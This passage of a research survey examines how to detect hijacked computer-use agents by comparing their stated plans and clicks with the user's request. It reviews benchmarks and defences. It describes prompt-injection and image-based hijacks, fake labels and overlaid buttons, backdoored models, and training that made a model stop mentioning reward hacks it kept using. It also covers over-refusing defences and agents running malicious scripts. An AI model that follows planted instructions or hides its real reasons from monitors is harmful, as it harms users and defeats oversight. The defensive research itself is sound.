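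They also tested the procedure on 648 steps that they had selected and labelled by hand. It caught 309 of 324 real mismatches (95.4%) but wrongly flagged 51 of 324 steps without one (15.7%). If the same error rates held for the 10,000 steps, the true share $p$ would satisfy

$$0.249 = 0.954\,p + 0.157\,(1 - p)$$

which gives $p \approx 11.5\%$, less than half the raw figure. The number of hand-labelled steps is small enough that anything from about 6% to 15% is plausible. The estimate also assumes that hand-picked steps are as easy to judge as ordinary ones, which may not be true.

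The agent took the correct action on 18.3% of the flagged steps, compared with 73.7% of the others. A mismatch is therefore a good warning that something has gone wrong, but in these tests the cause was always an ordinary error. Qu and colleagues examined 108 flagged steps and found the wrong type of action in 61% and the wrong target in 37%.

Chance seems to play some part in whether a model's action matches its stated plan. Cai and colleagues collected 23 steps on which their comparison model had stated a valid plan but then tried to launch an app instead. When they gave the model the same reasoning again and had it generate a new action, it chose the correct one 13 times.

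That comparison model had 9 billion parameters, and its general contradiction rate was similar to those of the other agents. Cai and colleagues tested it on 8,444 AndroidControl steps in the "High" setting, where the agent receives the overall goal but no instruction for each step. They counted a step as judgeable if the agent had written some reasoning, the rule could extract an action from it, and the dataset had a valid label. Of the 8,218 judgeable steps, the action was consistent with the plan on 6,879 (83.71%) and mismatched on the other 16.29%.

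Of those 1,339 mismatches, 1,279 involved the type of action or its direction. Only 19 concerned the position of a click, whereas Qu and colleagues found wrong targets in over a third of their sample. The rule probably accounts for most of the difference, because it compares positions only when the reasoning contains coordinates, and even then it allows a very large margin of error. It would count the agent that promised to click the download button and clicked Forward as consistent, since both actions are clicks, so a detector built on this rule would miss the wrong click.

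All of these agents are small by commercial standards, and the tests used recorded phone screens. Commercial models' actions may well contradict their stated reasoning less often. However, a detector would usually have only a summary or progress update from a commercial model, and a summary can leave out details the detector needs. Even a mismatch rate of 10% would produce about three false alarms in a 30-step task.

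### Training agents to do what they write

Part of the problem comes from how developers train agents. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same step several times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The score usually depends on the action alone but applies to everything the model wrote. If an agent correctly reasons that it should click Download but then clicks Forward, it is therefore penalised for the reasoning as well as the click.

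Cai and colleagues designed PACT to separate the two. During training, it looks for attempts in which the plan fits the reference action but the agent did something else that was wrong. It then makes two changes:

- It protects the plan. If $A_i$ is the attempt's score relative to the others, training uses $\max(A_i, 0)$ for the words of the plan, so a bad action can no longer make a good plan less likely.
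- It repairs the action. Keeping the reasoning fixed, it makes the reference action more likely and the agent's mistaken action less likely.

Both changes apply only during training, and the finished agent runs as before. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the success rate rose from 60.34% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 68.97% with PACT. On OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks, it rose from 40.92% to 44.17%.

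Consistency on AndroidControl High rose from 83.71% to 89.74%, but those figures overstate PACT's improvement because they exclude steps that the rule couldn't judge, which increased from 226 to 592. PACT's agent was consistent on 7,046 of 7,852 judgeable steps, compared with 6,879 of 8,218 for the comparison model. As a share of all 8,444 steps, consistency rose only from 81.5% to 83.4%. Mismatches fell substantially, from 1,339 to 806, but a detector would have had nothing to check on a larger share of steps.

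A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily follow its stated plans more closely. Cai and colleagues trained another version to correct wrong actions without considering whether the plan had been right. On a test of finding targets on phone screens, its accuracy rose from 91.82% to 96.01%, the same as PACT's. But its consistency fell to 80.04% on AndroidControl High, and from 86.39% to 78.47% in an easier setting where the agent also gets an instruction for each step. Presumably the model had learned to produce correct actions even after writing plans that called for different ones. A vendor could therefore release a more accurate agent that triggers more false alarms from this kind of detector.

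Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, reward consistency itself. Their system, Faithful-Agent, first learns from examples to go back or stop when the screen no longer supports the task. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r = \lambda R_{\mathrm{AM}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\mathrm{Cons}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.85$$

$R_{\mathrm{AM}}$ measures how well the action matches the reference, and $R_{\mathrm{Cons}}$ measures whether it fits the agent's reasoning. A rule searches the reasoning for words such as "type", "click" or "swipe" and checks whether the agent took that kind of action. Contradictions score low, while vague reasoning gets a neutral score, so that the agent gains little by being vague.

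The original model contradicted itself on 59.3% of test steps, but this rate doesn't reflect ordinary use because about two-fifths of the test consisted of deliberate traps, in which the researchers had covered or altered part of the screen or changed the instruction. Learning from examples reduced the rate to 27.6% before the consistency reward was introduced. After reinforcement learning, it was 23% to 27% without that reward and 16% to 17% with it. The researchers measured contradictions with the same criteria that defined the reward, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning which words satisfy those criteria.

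Rewarding only consistency ($\lambda = 0$) cut the agent's success rate on ordinary steps from 65.62% at the normal setting to 5.66%. On traps, where the right response was to back out, it still chose the correct type of action 98% of the time. It had probably learned to say it was going back and then do so, almost regardless of the screen, which kept its actions consistent with its stated reasoning.

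Cai and colleagues warn that agreement can also rise because the model adapts its plan to justify a wrong action. Some training data may encourage this. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a model takes a recorded action and writes a short thought to go with it. GUI-Libra's own method lets the writing model choose a different action if it has a good reason, and filters out results whose target and coordinates don't match. Even so, much of the reasoning in such data explains a click that somebody had already made. An agent that learns from it may become good at writing explanations that have little effect on its choice of action.

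Cai and colleagues checked by hand how often an agent's plan was correct when its action matched the plan. They compared PACT with a version that repaired actions but did not protect plans, on 24 difficult steps where both agents did what they had written. PACT's plan was correct on 18 steps and the other version's on 13. A check that only compared plan with action would have passed all 48 attempts, including the 17 with a wrong plan. It would also pass a plan-level hijack like the one in the invoice example.

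## Which hijacks make the stated plan and the action disagree

Whether a hijacked agent's stated plan and action disagree depends mostly on whether the attacker changes what the agent believes or only what it clicks. The table applies this distinction to the request to save the March invoice to the Invoices folder.

| Kind of compromise | What happens | Does the click depart from the stated plan? | Does it depart from the request? |
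|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-level hijack | The agent writes that it must forward some mail first, and clicks Forward | No | Yes |
| Steered choice | The agent writes that it will download the invoice, and downloads a fake one from the stranger's message | No | Yes, but a judge must know which invoice is real |
| Action-level hijack, through an image or a tampered model | The agent writes that it will click the download button, and clicks Forward | Yes | Yes |
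| Altered screen or page data | A false label makes Forward look like Download to the agent, which clicks it | Only if the detector has the true label | Yes, but a judge needs the true label too |
| Altered software | The agent chooses Download, and the software clicks Forward | Yes, if the detector sees the real click | Yes, if the judge sees the real click |
| Hidden consequence | The agent clicks Download as planned, and the file contains malware | No | Not until the effect appears |
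| Harmful context | The agent saves the invoice as asked, in a folder that outsiders can read | No | No |

Comparing clicks with the stated plan should therefore help most against action-level hijacks and altered software, but there is little evidence about what agents write during either kind of attack.

### Instructions and choices that enter the plan

The pop-up tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* show how a false belief gets into an agent's plan. Ding and colleagues read through the runs and found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to mistake the planted pop-ups for genuine system dialogs. Claude 4.5 Opus more often worked out that a pop-up hadn't come from the browser, and dismissed it. An agent that believes a dialog is real will plan to click the trusting option and then click it, so comparing its plan with its action won't reveal the hijack.

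A steered choice is harder to notice because the agent never leaves its task. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that had to pick one item, such as a hotel or a product, from a list. The attacker could change only what a seller might control, such as an item's title or picture. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the attacker's item on the altered screen but not on the matching clean one. The benchmark has 1,000 clean cases and 36,672 altered ones, from seven commercial apps and three simulated ones.

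AppAgent running on the open model Qwen2.5-VL completed 42.0% of its selections on clean screens from the commercial apps. Under the strongest attack, it completed 72.4%, and the attack succeeded 45.8% of the time. The share of acceptable choices also rose, from 28.4% to 46.9%. Agents under attack spent less time searching, filtering and scrolling, and committed to an item sooner. Someone watching only for failed tasks or odd detours would think the attacked agent was performing better.

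Commercial models were harder to steer. In the simulated apps, the same attack succeeded 49.8% of the time against Qwen3-VL and 3.8% of the time against GPT-5.2, though a different attack reached 23.4% against GPT-5.2.

The wording of the request determines whether a choice steered by an attacker violates it. If the user asks for the cheapest hotel and the agent books a more expensive one, a judge can detect the violation by comparing prices. But if the user asks for any nice restaurant, every restaurant on the list is acceptable, so the agent can pick the attacker's without violating the request.

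Hu and colleagues also tested whether the agent's planning text helps a detector, using another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as the detector. One version received only the screen, while the other also received the user's task and what the agent had written. Neither version flagged a clean screen.

| Attack | Recall from the screen alone | Recall with the planning text added |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 99.7% | 60–77% |
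| Context Ignore | 97.0% | 53–69% |
| Fake Completion | 79.3% | 8–20% |
| Escape | 21.2% | 0–5% |
| Naive | 18.2% | 0–9% |

The ranges cover four agent frameworks, each with two models. The detector's much worse results with planning text may not come from reading the plan, because the two versions had different instructions. The screen-only version had to decide whether the image contained an injection. The version with planning text had to decide whether the image had manipulated the agent's plan, so "no" was the right answer whenever the agent had ignored the injection. The two versions probably also judged different sets of screens, since the rates with planning text all correspond to whole numbers out of 75 and the screen-only rates don't.

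The attack success rates help to distinguish hijacks the detector missed from screens it was right not to flag because the attack failed. Against AppAgent on Qwen2.5-VL, the Combined attack succeeded 45.8% of the time and the detector with planning text flagged 72.0% of the screens, so it may have caught nearly all of the successful attacks. The Naive attack succeeded 15.4% of the time, but the detector flagged only 2.7% of the screens. If those rates are comparable, it missed more than four in five of the successful attacks.

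Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra text introduced noise or conflicting signals. Another possibility is that a steered agent gives ordinary reasons for choosing the attacker's item, and those reasons mislead the detector. Either way, the planning text is weak evidence for detecting an attack that has already shaped it.

### Images that push out a command

The image attack in *AgentHijack* comes closest to a tested action-level hijack, because the image contains no instruction for the agent to reason about. Liu and colleagues tested 600 combinations of 15 attacker goals, two web pages, four harmless tasks and five small open models. The goals included copying a private key and deleting a folder of course notes. The attacker's command appeared in the model's output in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software accepted it as a valid action in 47.0%, and the attack changed the machine as the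 attacker intended in 20.3%.

With Qwen3.5-4B, 55.8% of cases ended in a real change. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time but never caused the change, because it misclicked or repeated itself when it had to act over several steps.

These numbers don't show whether a plan-action detector would have caught the attack. Liu and colleagues searched the whole output for the command, and they don't report what the agent had written about its next step in the 122 successful cases. A case is an action-level hijack if the agent wrote that it would continue with the user's task and then typed the command anyway, but a plan-level hijack with an unusual cause if it announced the command first. An image could plausibly change the agent's action without changing its stated plan, but this experiment does not establish that.

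Failed attacks might be easier to spot. Aguvis-7B, another of the models, often wrote explanations or broken pieces of a command, which the software rejected. A detector that reads the rejected output as well as the accepted actions could notice a failed attempt before a later one succeeds.

The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between the agent's actions and the user's request. All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, so the agent departed from the request only when it typed the attacker's command. A detector that checked only whether the agent was typing in a terminal, and not what it typed, would have had no basis for flagging the attack.

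The image attack was also very sensitive to position. In a control test, it produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight neighbouring positions. A second model looking at a shifted or cropped copy of the screenshot might therefore choose a different action from the attacked agent, which would expose the hijack. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker could presumably look for images that work in more than one position.

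If the model itself has a backdoor, its stated plan and action can either disagree or match, because whoever trained the backdoor can influence both what the model writes and what it clicks. The plan might stay innocent while the agent clicks Forward, or the agent might give a plausible reason for forwarding and then do it. An attacker who expects a plan-action check would choose the second.

Even when an action-level hijack does produce a mismatch, it looks the same as an ordinary misclick.

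### When the agent has the wrong label for a button

Some agents receive a screenshot along with a text description of the page, taken from the browser's internal record or from the descriptions that programs provide for screen readers. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the text and the screenshot conflict.

In their main test, they took 120 pieces of text on real web pages and replaced each one in the description with other text from the same page. The picture stayed as it was. For example, a control might read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the description. The model then had to choose which text the control displayed. To exclude cases where the model simply couldn't read the picture, the researchers defined a perception-fusion gap:

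$$\mathrm{PFG} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = b_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of tests where the model answered correctly from the picture alone, $\hat{y}_i$ is its answer when it has both the picture and the description, and $b_i$ is the false text in the description. The gap ranged from 30% to 75% across seven models. Two people given the same picture and description on a sample of tests followed the false text 3% of the time.

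The same thing happens without anyone editing the page. On live websites, clocks, counters and price tickers can change after the software records the description but before it takes the screenshot. In a small set of 42 tests from 11 sites, four open models followed the outdated text 38% to 88% of the time.

False labels also lead to wrong clicks. Zhang and colleagues asked agents to click an element with a given label. When the screen and the description disagreed, three open models chose the element with that label in the description 80% to 100% of the time. They made errors at most 5% of the time when the two agreed.

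In the invoice task, suppose the description calls the Forward button "Download". The agent writes that it will click the download button, finds that name in the description and clicks Forward. A detector that looks up the button in the same description will report a match, while one that reads the label from the screen will report a mismatch. So a detector should not build its map of the controls from the text the agent relied on, even though that text is often the easiest source to get.

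The model's stated belief about the screen helps predict its click. In a test of GPT-5.4 on 120 conflicts between the description and the picture, the model clicked wrongly 65% of the time when its stated belief followed the description and 26% of the time when it followed the picture. A detector would need the true label to catch the errors where the model believed the description. When the model believed the picture, a wrong click contradicted its own correct account of the screen.

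The detector also has to act before the agent clicks. Zhang and colleagues ran short browser tasks in which false text created a conflict at the first step only, and the information afterwards was accurate. On tasks that needed two or more steps, agents that followed the false text recovered at most 3% of the time.

Agents that click by coordinates are less exposed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false text in 11% of clicks when it gave a screen position and in 98% when it named the element by its label. But giving positions also made it less accurate, with a 43% error rate when nothing conflicted. In 84% of tests, the model also acted on an element that was in the description but not on the screen. An agent that receives only screenshots avoids this particular attack.

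Zhang and colleagues propose a consistency gate to catch these errors. It works in three steps:

1. Crop the screenshot around the element the agent wants to click.
2. Ask a model whether the crop shows what the agent is looking for.
3. If it doesn't, look through the other elements on the screen for one that does, and click that instead.

This is essentially a plan-action check that takes the target from the picture. The researchers compared it with an instruction to trust the screenshot and with a simpler check that refuses the click when the crop looks wrong. These are the results for four open models on browser tasks with false labels:

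| Defence | Task errors | Clicks on the falsely labelled element |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 93–98% |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 95–100% | 92–97% |
| Refusal when the crop looks wrong | 96–100% | 22–38% |
| Consistency gate | 56–75% | 28–43% |

The instruction barely changed anything. The gate was the only defence that reduced both kinds of failure, and it cut task errors by 24 to 44 points. But the simple refusal was slightly better at detecting hijacks. A refusal counts as a task error here because the agent doesn't finish the task, but a detector is meant to stop the click, and a person can finish the task.

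Even with the gate, agents clicked the wrong element in more than a quarter of conflicts. The gate needs about two extra model calls per action, or three to five on crowded phone screens. It relies on the recorded positions of the elements, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who alters them. The conflicts in this study were edits and outdated pages, so its figures don't measure how well the gate would work against someone trying to defeat it.

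An attacker can also alter the screen image the agent sees. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes agents that misperceive the screen and so approve an action they would otherwise refuse. For example, an attacker could draw an image of a download button over the Forward button, so that an agent trying to download a file clicks Forward instead. The paper combines a check on the image around the click with a check on the text of the agent's reasons, and finds that they catch different failures. The image check is good at detecting that a click will land on the wrong control, while the text check helps when the control looks harmless. An "OK" button reveals very little, but the agent's text reveals the hijack if it says "I'll click OK to send the mailbox to this address."

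If the attacker has altered the software that carries out clicks, both checks can pass, because the model chose Download for sound reasons and the crop showed the right button. The detector can find the mismatch only if it has data on where the mouse actually clicked, which it could get from the operating system or infer from the next screenshot.

### Clicks that match and still do harm

When an action has a hidden consequence, the agent's plan and action still agree because the agent doesn't know what the action will do. OS-Blind, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, includes 13 tasks in which a software project's setup script contains harmful code. Both Claude models read the project's instructions, stated that they planned to run the script, and ran it without opening it. Opus caused harm in nine of the 13 tasks and Sonnet in ten.

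Opus was more careful with scripts that arrived as email attachments. It often displayed the code first and recognised suspicious names in it, which probably helps explain why it caused harm in 28.1% of the malware tasks, compared with 50.0% for Sonnet. A detector could also inspect a file or a link's destination before allowing the click, but it would then be using evidence beyond the plan and the button.

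In a harmful context, the agent may see enough to recognize the harm and still continue. All 300 OS-Blind tasks start from an innocent request. Some involve a deceptive website or a scam email, and in others the danger is in what the task produces. Most of the agents caused harm in more than 90% of the tasks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%. As in the pop-up tasks, a task counted if at least one of three runs caused harm, so the rates for single runs would be lower.

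In one type of task, Opus wrote that it was looking at a sports betting and gambling website and then produced the strategy guide the user had asked for. In another, it read out abusive messages word for word before forwarding them as requested. The request, the reasoning and the actions agreed in both cases, so there was no mismatch to detect. A judge could still object to the result as undesirable, but it would need a standard of harm beyond the request itself.

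Checking the agent's reasoning for signs of danger can still help in such cases. MirrorGuard, a defence that Ding and colleagues tested, reads the reasoning together with the screen at each step and rewrites the reasoning if it detects a risk. On 50 difficult tasks, it reduced the share with harmful outcomes from 100% to 24% for one open model and from 96% to 70% for another. It also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. The researchers couldn't apply it to Claude because it needs access to the raw reasoning.

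Agents rarely reconsider a task once they have started it. When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, even if the danger became visible later.

Splitting the work between models raised Sonnet's rate of harmful outcomes from 73.0% alone to 92.7% inside CoAct-1, where one model divides the task into subtasks and another does the clicking. To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but not inside CoAct-1. They ran Sonnet alone on these tasks again, and it caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original request and in 79.1% when given CoAct-1's list of subtasks instead.

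Sonnet then reconstructed the user's request from the subtasks and the first screenshot. When run from the reconstructed requests, 86.1% of the tasks led to harm. A detector attached to the clicking model needs the user's original words. It would have a similar problem if it saw only an instruction such as "type the username", because a click can match that instruction perfectly.

### Does the reasoning reflect what drives the click?

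An agent's written reasoning can accurately state what it will do without explaining why. A hijacked agent might write "I'll click Forward" without mentioning the email that contained the instruction. A plan-action check only needs the reasoning to state the next step accurately. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of an injection would miss this hijack because it needs the reason for that step.

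Models often state their intentions openly. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that a frontier model's reasoning commonly spelled out its strategies for getting around a task, and that a weaker model could catch it cheating by reading that reasoning. The paper leaves open whether the reasoning includes everything that matters. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined that question for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that their reasoning does not always do so.

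In the study of false labels, Zhang and colleagues had models report whether each answer came from the picture or the description. When the strongest model followed the description, it never said that it had relied on the picture. This result is more encouraging, but the models had to fill in a field naming the source, so it may not be good evidence of what they would volunteer in a free-form plan.

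Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to figures quoted from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacks in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words related to them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

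If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. The run with the penalty wasn't part of any production model and didn't involve clicks or hijacks, but it shows that a model can learn to stop mentioning a behavior while continuing it.

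Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well a model can control its written reasoning. Such a model might be able to state a harmless plan if an attack or a backdoor required it. A plan-action check can detect a harmful click more easily when it follows a harmless plan than when the agent describes the click correctly but gives a false reason for it.

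Training agents to match their clicks to their plans, as Faithful-Agent does, also rewards them for what they write. The penalty in Google's run targeted a different behaviour, so the result may not carry over. But a developer who used a detector's alarms as a training signal would take a similar risk, since the agent could learn to write plans that don't set off the detector.

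## Checking each action against the user's request

In a plan-level hijack, the agent writes that it must forward some mail and then forwards it, so comparing the action with the stated plan doesn't reveal the attack. It is better to compare the action with the user's request, which the attacker who sent the email can't change. If the user asked the agent to save the March invoice to a folder, that task doesn't involve sending mail to an outside address, whatever reason the agent gives.

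The drawback is that a request leaves out most of the steps, including harmless ones such as scrolling, signing in again, closing a dialog or creating a missing folder. A judge that allowed only the steps mentioned would flag most of a normal run, but allowing anything that might be useful would let through attacks that have a plausible justification.

Some requests also tell the agent to follow instructions it hasn't read yet. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete their to-do list, which includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. The user wants both done, although the request doesn't mention them. If other people can add to the list, an attacker still can't change the request, but can change what it refers to by adding an item that looks just like the user's own.

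### Comparing instructions, or guessing the task

Task Shield, the system that Jia and colleagues built, splits the conversation into separate instructions and compares them in pairs:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages. These form the set of user tasks, $T_u$.
2. The model also extracts instructions from what the agent writes, the tool calls it proposes and the results that tools return.
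3. For each of these instructions $e$ and each user task $t$, the model gives a score $c(e,t)$ between 0 and 1 for how much $e$ contributes to $t$.
4. The system adds up the scores and flags the instruction if the total is zero:

$$C(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e,t)$$

5. If the flagged instruction is a tool call, the system blocks it and sends the agent a warning along with a reminder of the user's tasks.

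A step can get a high or medium score even if the user didn't mention it. If the user asks the agent to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high. If the user asks the agent to share a budget without saying where it is, searching the recent files gets a medium score, because the search is reasonable but might find nothing.

The threshold is very lenient, since any action that scores above zero passes. Adding up the scores also weakens the check for longer requests. If the user asks for ten things, an injected action has ten chances to be scored as slightly useful.

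Even so, Task Shield worked well on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, now a very old model. It cut the strongest attack's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. The attack success rate with Task Shield was highest in banking, at 6.25%, perhaps because an injected payment looks much like a requested one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers might fool the language model that does the extracting and scoring.

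*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes InferAct, a system that has a model guess the agent's task from what the agent has done and seen. The model then checks whether completing the guessed task would also complete the user's real one. In one shopping run, InferAct detected that the agent was about to buy custom-sized blackout shades when the user had asked for shades measuring 66 by 66 inches.

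The model checks whether completing the guessed task would also complete the user's task, but not the reverse. The guessed task can therefore be more specific than the request. For example, buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs satisfies a request for a vanity bench. If the guessed task would not complete the user's, but the agent may not have finished, the model also checks whether the agent is on the right track.

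Fang and colleagues did not design InferAct to catch attackers, and its one-way comparison leaves a gap that an attacker could use. Suppose the hijacked agent saves the invoice and then forwards the mail. The guessed task is now to save the invoice and forward some mail. Completing that task also completes the user's request, so InferAct would stop there and allow the agent to send the mail.

InferAct runs only when the agent attempts an action people have marked as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now". It alerts the user, who makes the final decision. It also assumes that the request is clear, but a judge can infer requirements that a clear request doesn't contain. When a user asked a household agent to heat an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4-Turbo's response raised the question of whether the apple needed slicing first.

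### Auditing the agent's whole record

Meta's *AlignmentCheck* describes a model that audits an agent's reasoning and actions together. Its prompt contains a few worked examples, followed by the user's objective and the record of the run so far. The model looks for signs that the agent has started to pursue a goal the user didn't set.

In one example from Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent booked an appointment and sent a confirmation email, as the user had asked, and then tried to attach a malicious file. The auditor noted that the earlier steps served the request but the attachment did not, and the system called for human review. In another example, an agent reread the user's latest message before looking up a code repository. The user hadn't asked it to reread the message, but the auditor accepted this as a way of confirming the request.

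AlignmentCheck belongs to a package of defences that Meta uses in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the package, describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental". Meta also says that AlignmentCheck works with black-box models, but with a commercial model it would have to audit a summary or a progress update instead of the raw reasoning.

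OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* similarly compares each action with the user's goal and returns a confidence score. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent looks it up, which scores 0.1, below the alarm threshold of 0.7. The tool is meant to ignore actions that are reasonable but not the best choice, and to flag private data unrelated to the request.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the judge

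A judge that sees everything the agent has read can be manipulated by the same injection. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by showing the judge only the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed tool call and a history of earlier tool calls. The history gives a short summary or status for each call and leaves out the emails and web pages themselves.

The judge checks, in order, whether this assistant should be using the tool at all, whether the goal of the call fits the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. Forwarding mail during the invoice task would fail the goal check. But if the user had asked the agent to send the invoice to an accountant, and an injection had replaced the accountant's address, only the argument check would catch the wrong recipient, because the tool and the goal would both look right.

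When Ying and colleagues removed AgentVisor's check on goals, 13.33% of indirect injections succeeded, and 8.89% succeeded without the check on arguments. With all the checks in place, the strongest attack on AgentDojo succeeded 0.69% of the time, compared with 45.14% for an undefended agent. When it wasn't under attack, the agent completed 85% of its tasks with or without AgentVisor, but AgentVisor raised the average time per task from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds.

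After a failed check, the agent receives feedback from the judge on which rule it broke and what it may still do. The agent then gets one more try, and the new call runs without a second audit. Allowing two or three rounds did not reduce the attack success rate any further. Under indirect attack, the agent completed 13.33% of the users' tasks when the system just blocked bad calls, compared with 66.67% when it received feedback and could try again.

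This isolation can deprive the judge of information it needs to check an action. For example, a brief summary of a to-do list may leave out the electricity bill. The problem is worse for a computer-use agent, because the proposed action might be a click at (1306, 894), and identifying that as a click on the Forward button requires seeing the screen. Another component would have to label the click from a screenshot that includes the attacker's content. AgentVisor handles only text so far, and Ying and colleagues leave images to future work.

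### Training the agent to make the comparison itself

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, build the comparison into the agent. Their method, RETA, trains the agent to write some reasoning before each tool call, and a judge scores that reasoning on two conditions:

- The agent identifies anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect it away from the user's task.
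- The planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone, whatever instructions the tool outputs contain.

The training has two stages. First, a model learns to write injections, with rewards for attacks that work and for strategies that earlier attacks haven't used. Then the agent practises against these injections, with separate rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning well.

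On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, RETA cut the average success rate of six attacks from 32.1% to 2.92%, even though the attacks kept revising their injections in response to the defence. Each attack ran on only 40 cases, so a single case moves an attack's rate by 2.5 points. With no attack, the agent completed 60.8% of tasks, down slightly from 61.9%. The reasoning seems to matter, since adding it in an earlier experiment with simpler training cut the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.19%.

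He et al. criticise Task Shield for not checking whether the next action follows from the user's task. This seems inconsistent with Jia et al.'s algorithm, which scores each tool call against the user's tasks and blocks it if the total score is zero.

In some successful attacks on RETA, the agent wrote that the injected goal was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. Comparing the reasoning with the action could have caught the hijack, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed. In other runs, the agent refused to use information that the task needed, just because it came from a tool. The rule that tool calls must follow from the user's task alone may encourage this, since paying the electricity bill doesn't follow from "complete my to-do list" until the agent has read the list.

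### A benchmark of misaligned clicks

Most of these systems check tool calls that have readable names, but Ning and colleagues work with the clicks and keystrokes of computer-use agents. They count an action as misaligned if it fails any of three conditions for fitting the user's request. Each condition corresponds to a category in their benchmark, MisActBench.

| What goes wrong | Category | Labelled steps |
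|---|---|---|
| The action serves somebody else's instruction | Malicious instruction following | 562 |
| The action has harmful consequences, without an attacker | Harmful unintended behaviour | 210 |
| The action doesn't contribute to the task, but does no harm | Other task-irrelevant behaviour | 228 |
| Nothing | Aligned | 1,264 |

The 2,264 steps come from 558 runs. To collect the attacks, the researchers ran several agents, all now old, on four existing collections of tasks with instructions planted on the screen, and kept the runs in which the attack succeeded.

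Agents rarely do serious harm by accident, so the researchers created most of those cases deliberately. They had a model choose one of 13 kinds of mistake, such as deleting a file or changing a system setting, and insert it into a normal run. In one of these runs, the user asks for the subtitles from a video, and the agent extracts them but then deletes the video, as if cleaning up.

Three people labelled each step independently and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). Under their guidelines, an action counted as aligned if it could plausibly help. They could also see the screen after the action, unlike a detector that checks actions before they happen. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space, so the benchmark probably has fewer trivial steps than ordinary use.

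### How DeAction judges a click

Ning and colleagues' detector, DeAction, intercepts each action before it runs. In the March invoice task, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The agent proposes clicking the search box. A model makes a fast check of whether the action is clearly part of the task, with a one-sentence explanation. It is, so the click goes ahead.
2. Later, the agent proposes clicking Forward. The fast check can't clear this action, so DeAction starts a longer analysis in four parts:
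   - *Injection analysis:* The email on the screen tells AI assistants to forward mail.
   - *Action understanding:* The click would land on the Forward button.
   - *Outcome prediction:* The click would start a message that could carry private mail to a stranger.
   - *Misalignment analysis:* Forwarding mail doesn't help to save an invoice, and it could expose confidential information.
3. DeAction flags the click and sends this analysis to the agent, which proposes something else. DeAction judges the new proposal in the same way. In the tests, the agent could revise an action up to three times.

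The judge also needs a record of what has happened so far. After each action, a model compares the screens before and after and writes a short description of what changed. The descriptions average 41 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while a screenshot takes more than 1,000. Using descriptions instead of a history of screenshots improved detection and reduced the time per step from 18 seconds to 11.

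Ning and colleagues compared DeAction with adapted versions of Task Shield and InferAct on MisActBench. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% |

These figures cover all misaligned actions, not just hijacks. Because 44% of the steps are misaligned, a detector that flagged everything would have 44% precision. InferAct did only a little better, with 47% to 56% across four judge models. But Fang and colleagues designed InferAct to check a few critical actions, not every click, so the comparison puts it at somewhat of a disadvantage. DeAction's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of aligned steps.

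DeAction caught 89.86% of actions that followed planted instructions, 73.81% of harmful accidents and 67.70% of irrelevant actions. These rates imply an overall recall of about 81%, higher than the 76.8% in the main results, so they probably come from a different run. Either way, the main recall figure likely understates how well DeAction detects hijacks in this benchmark.

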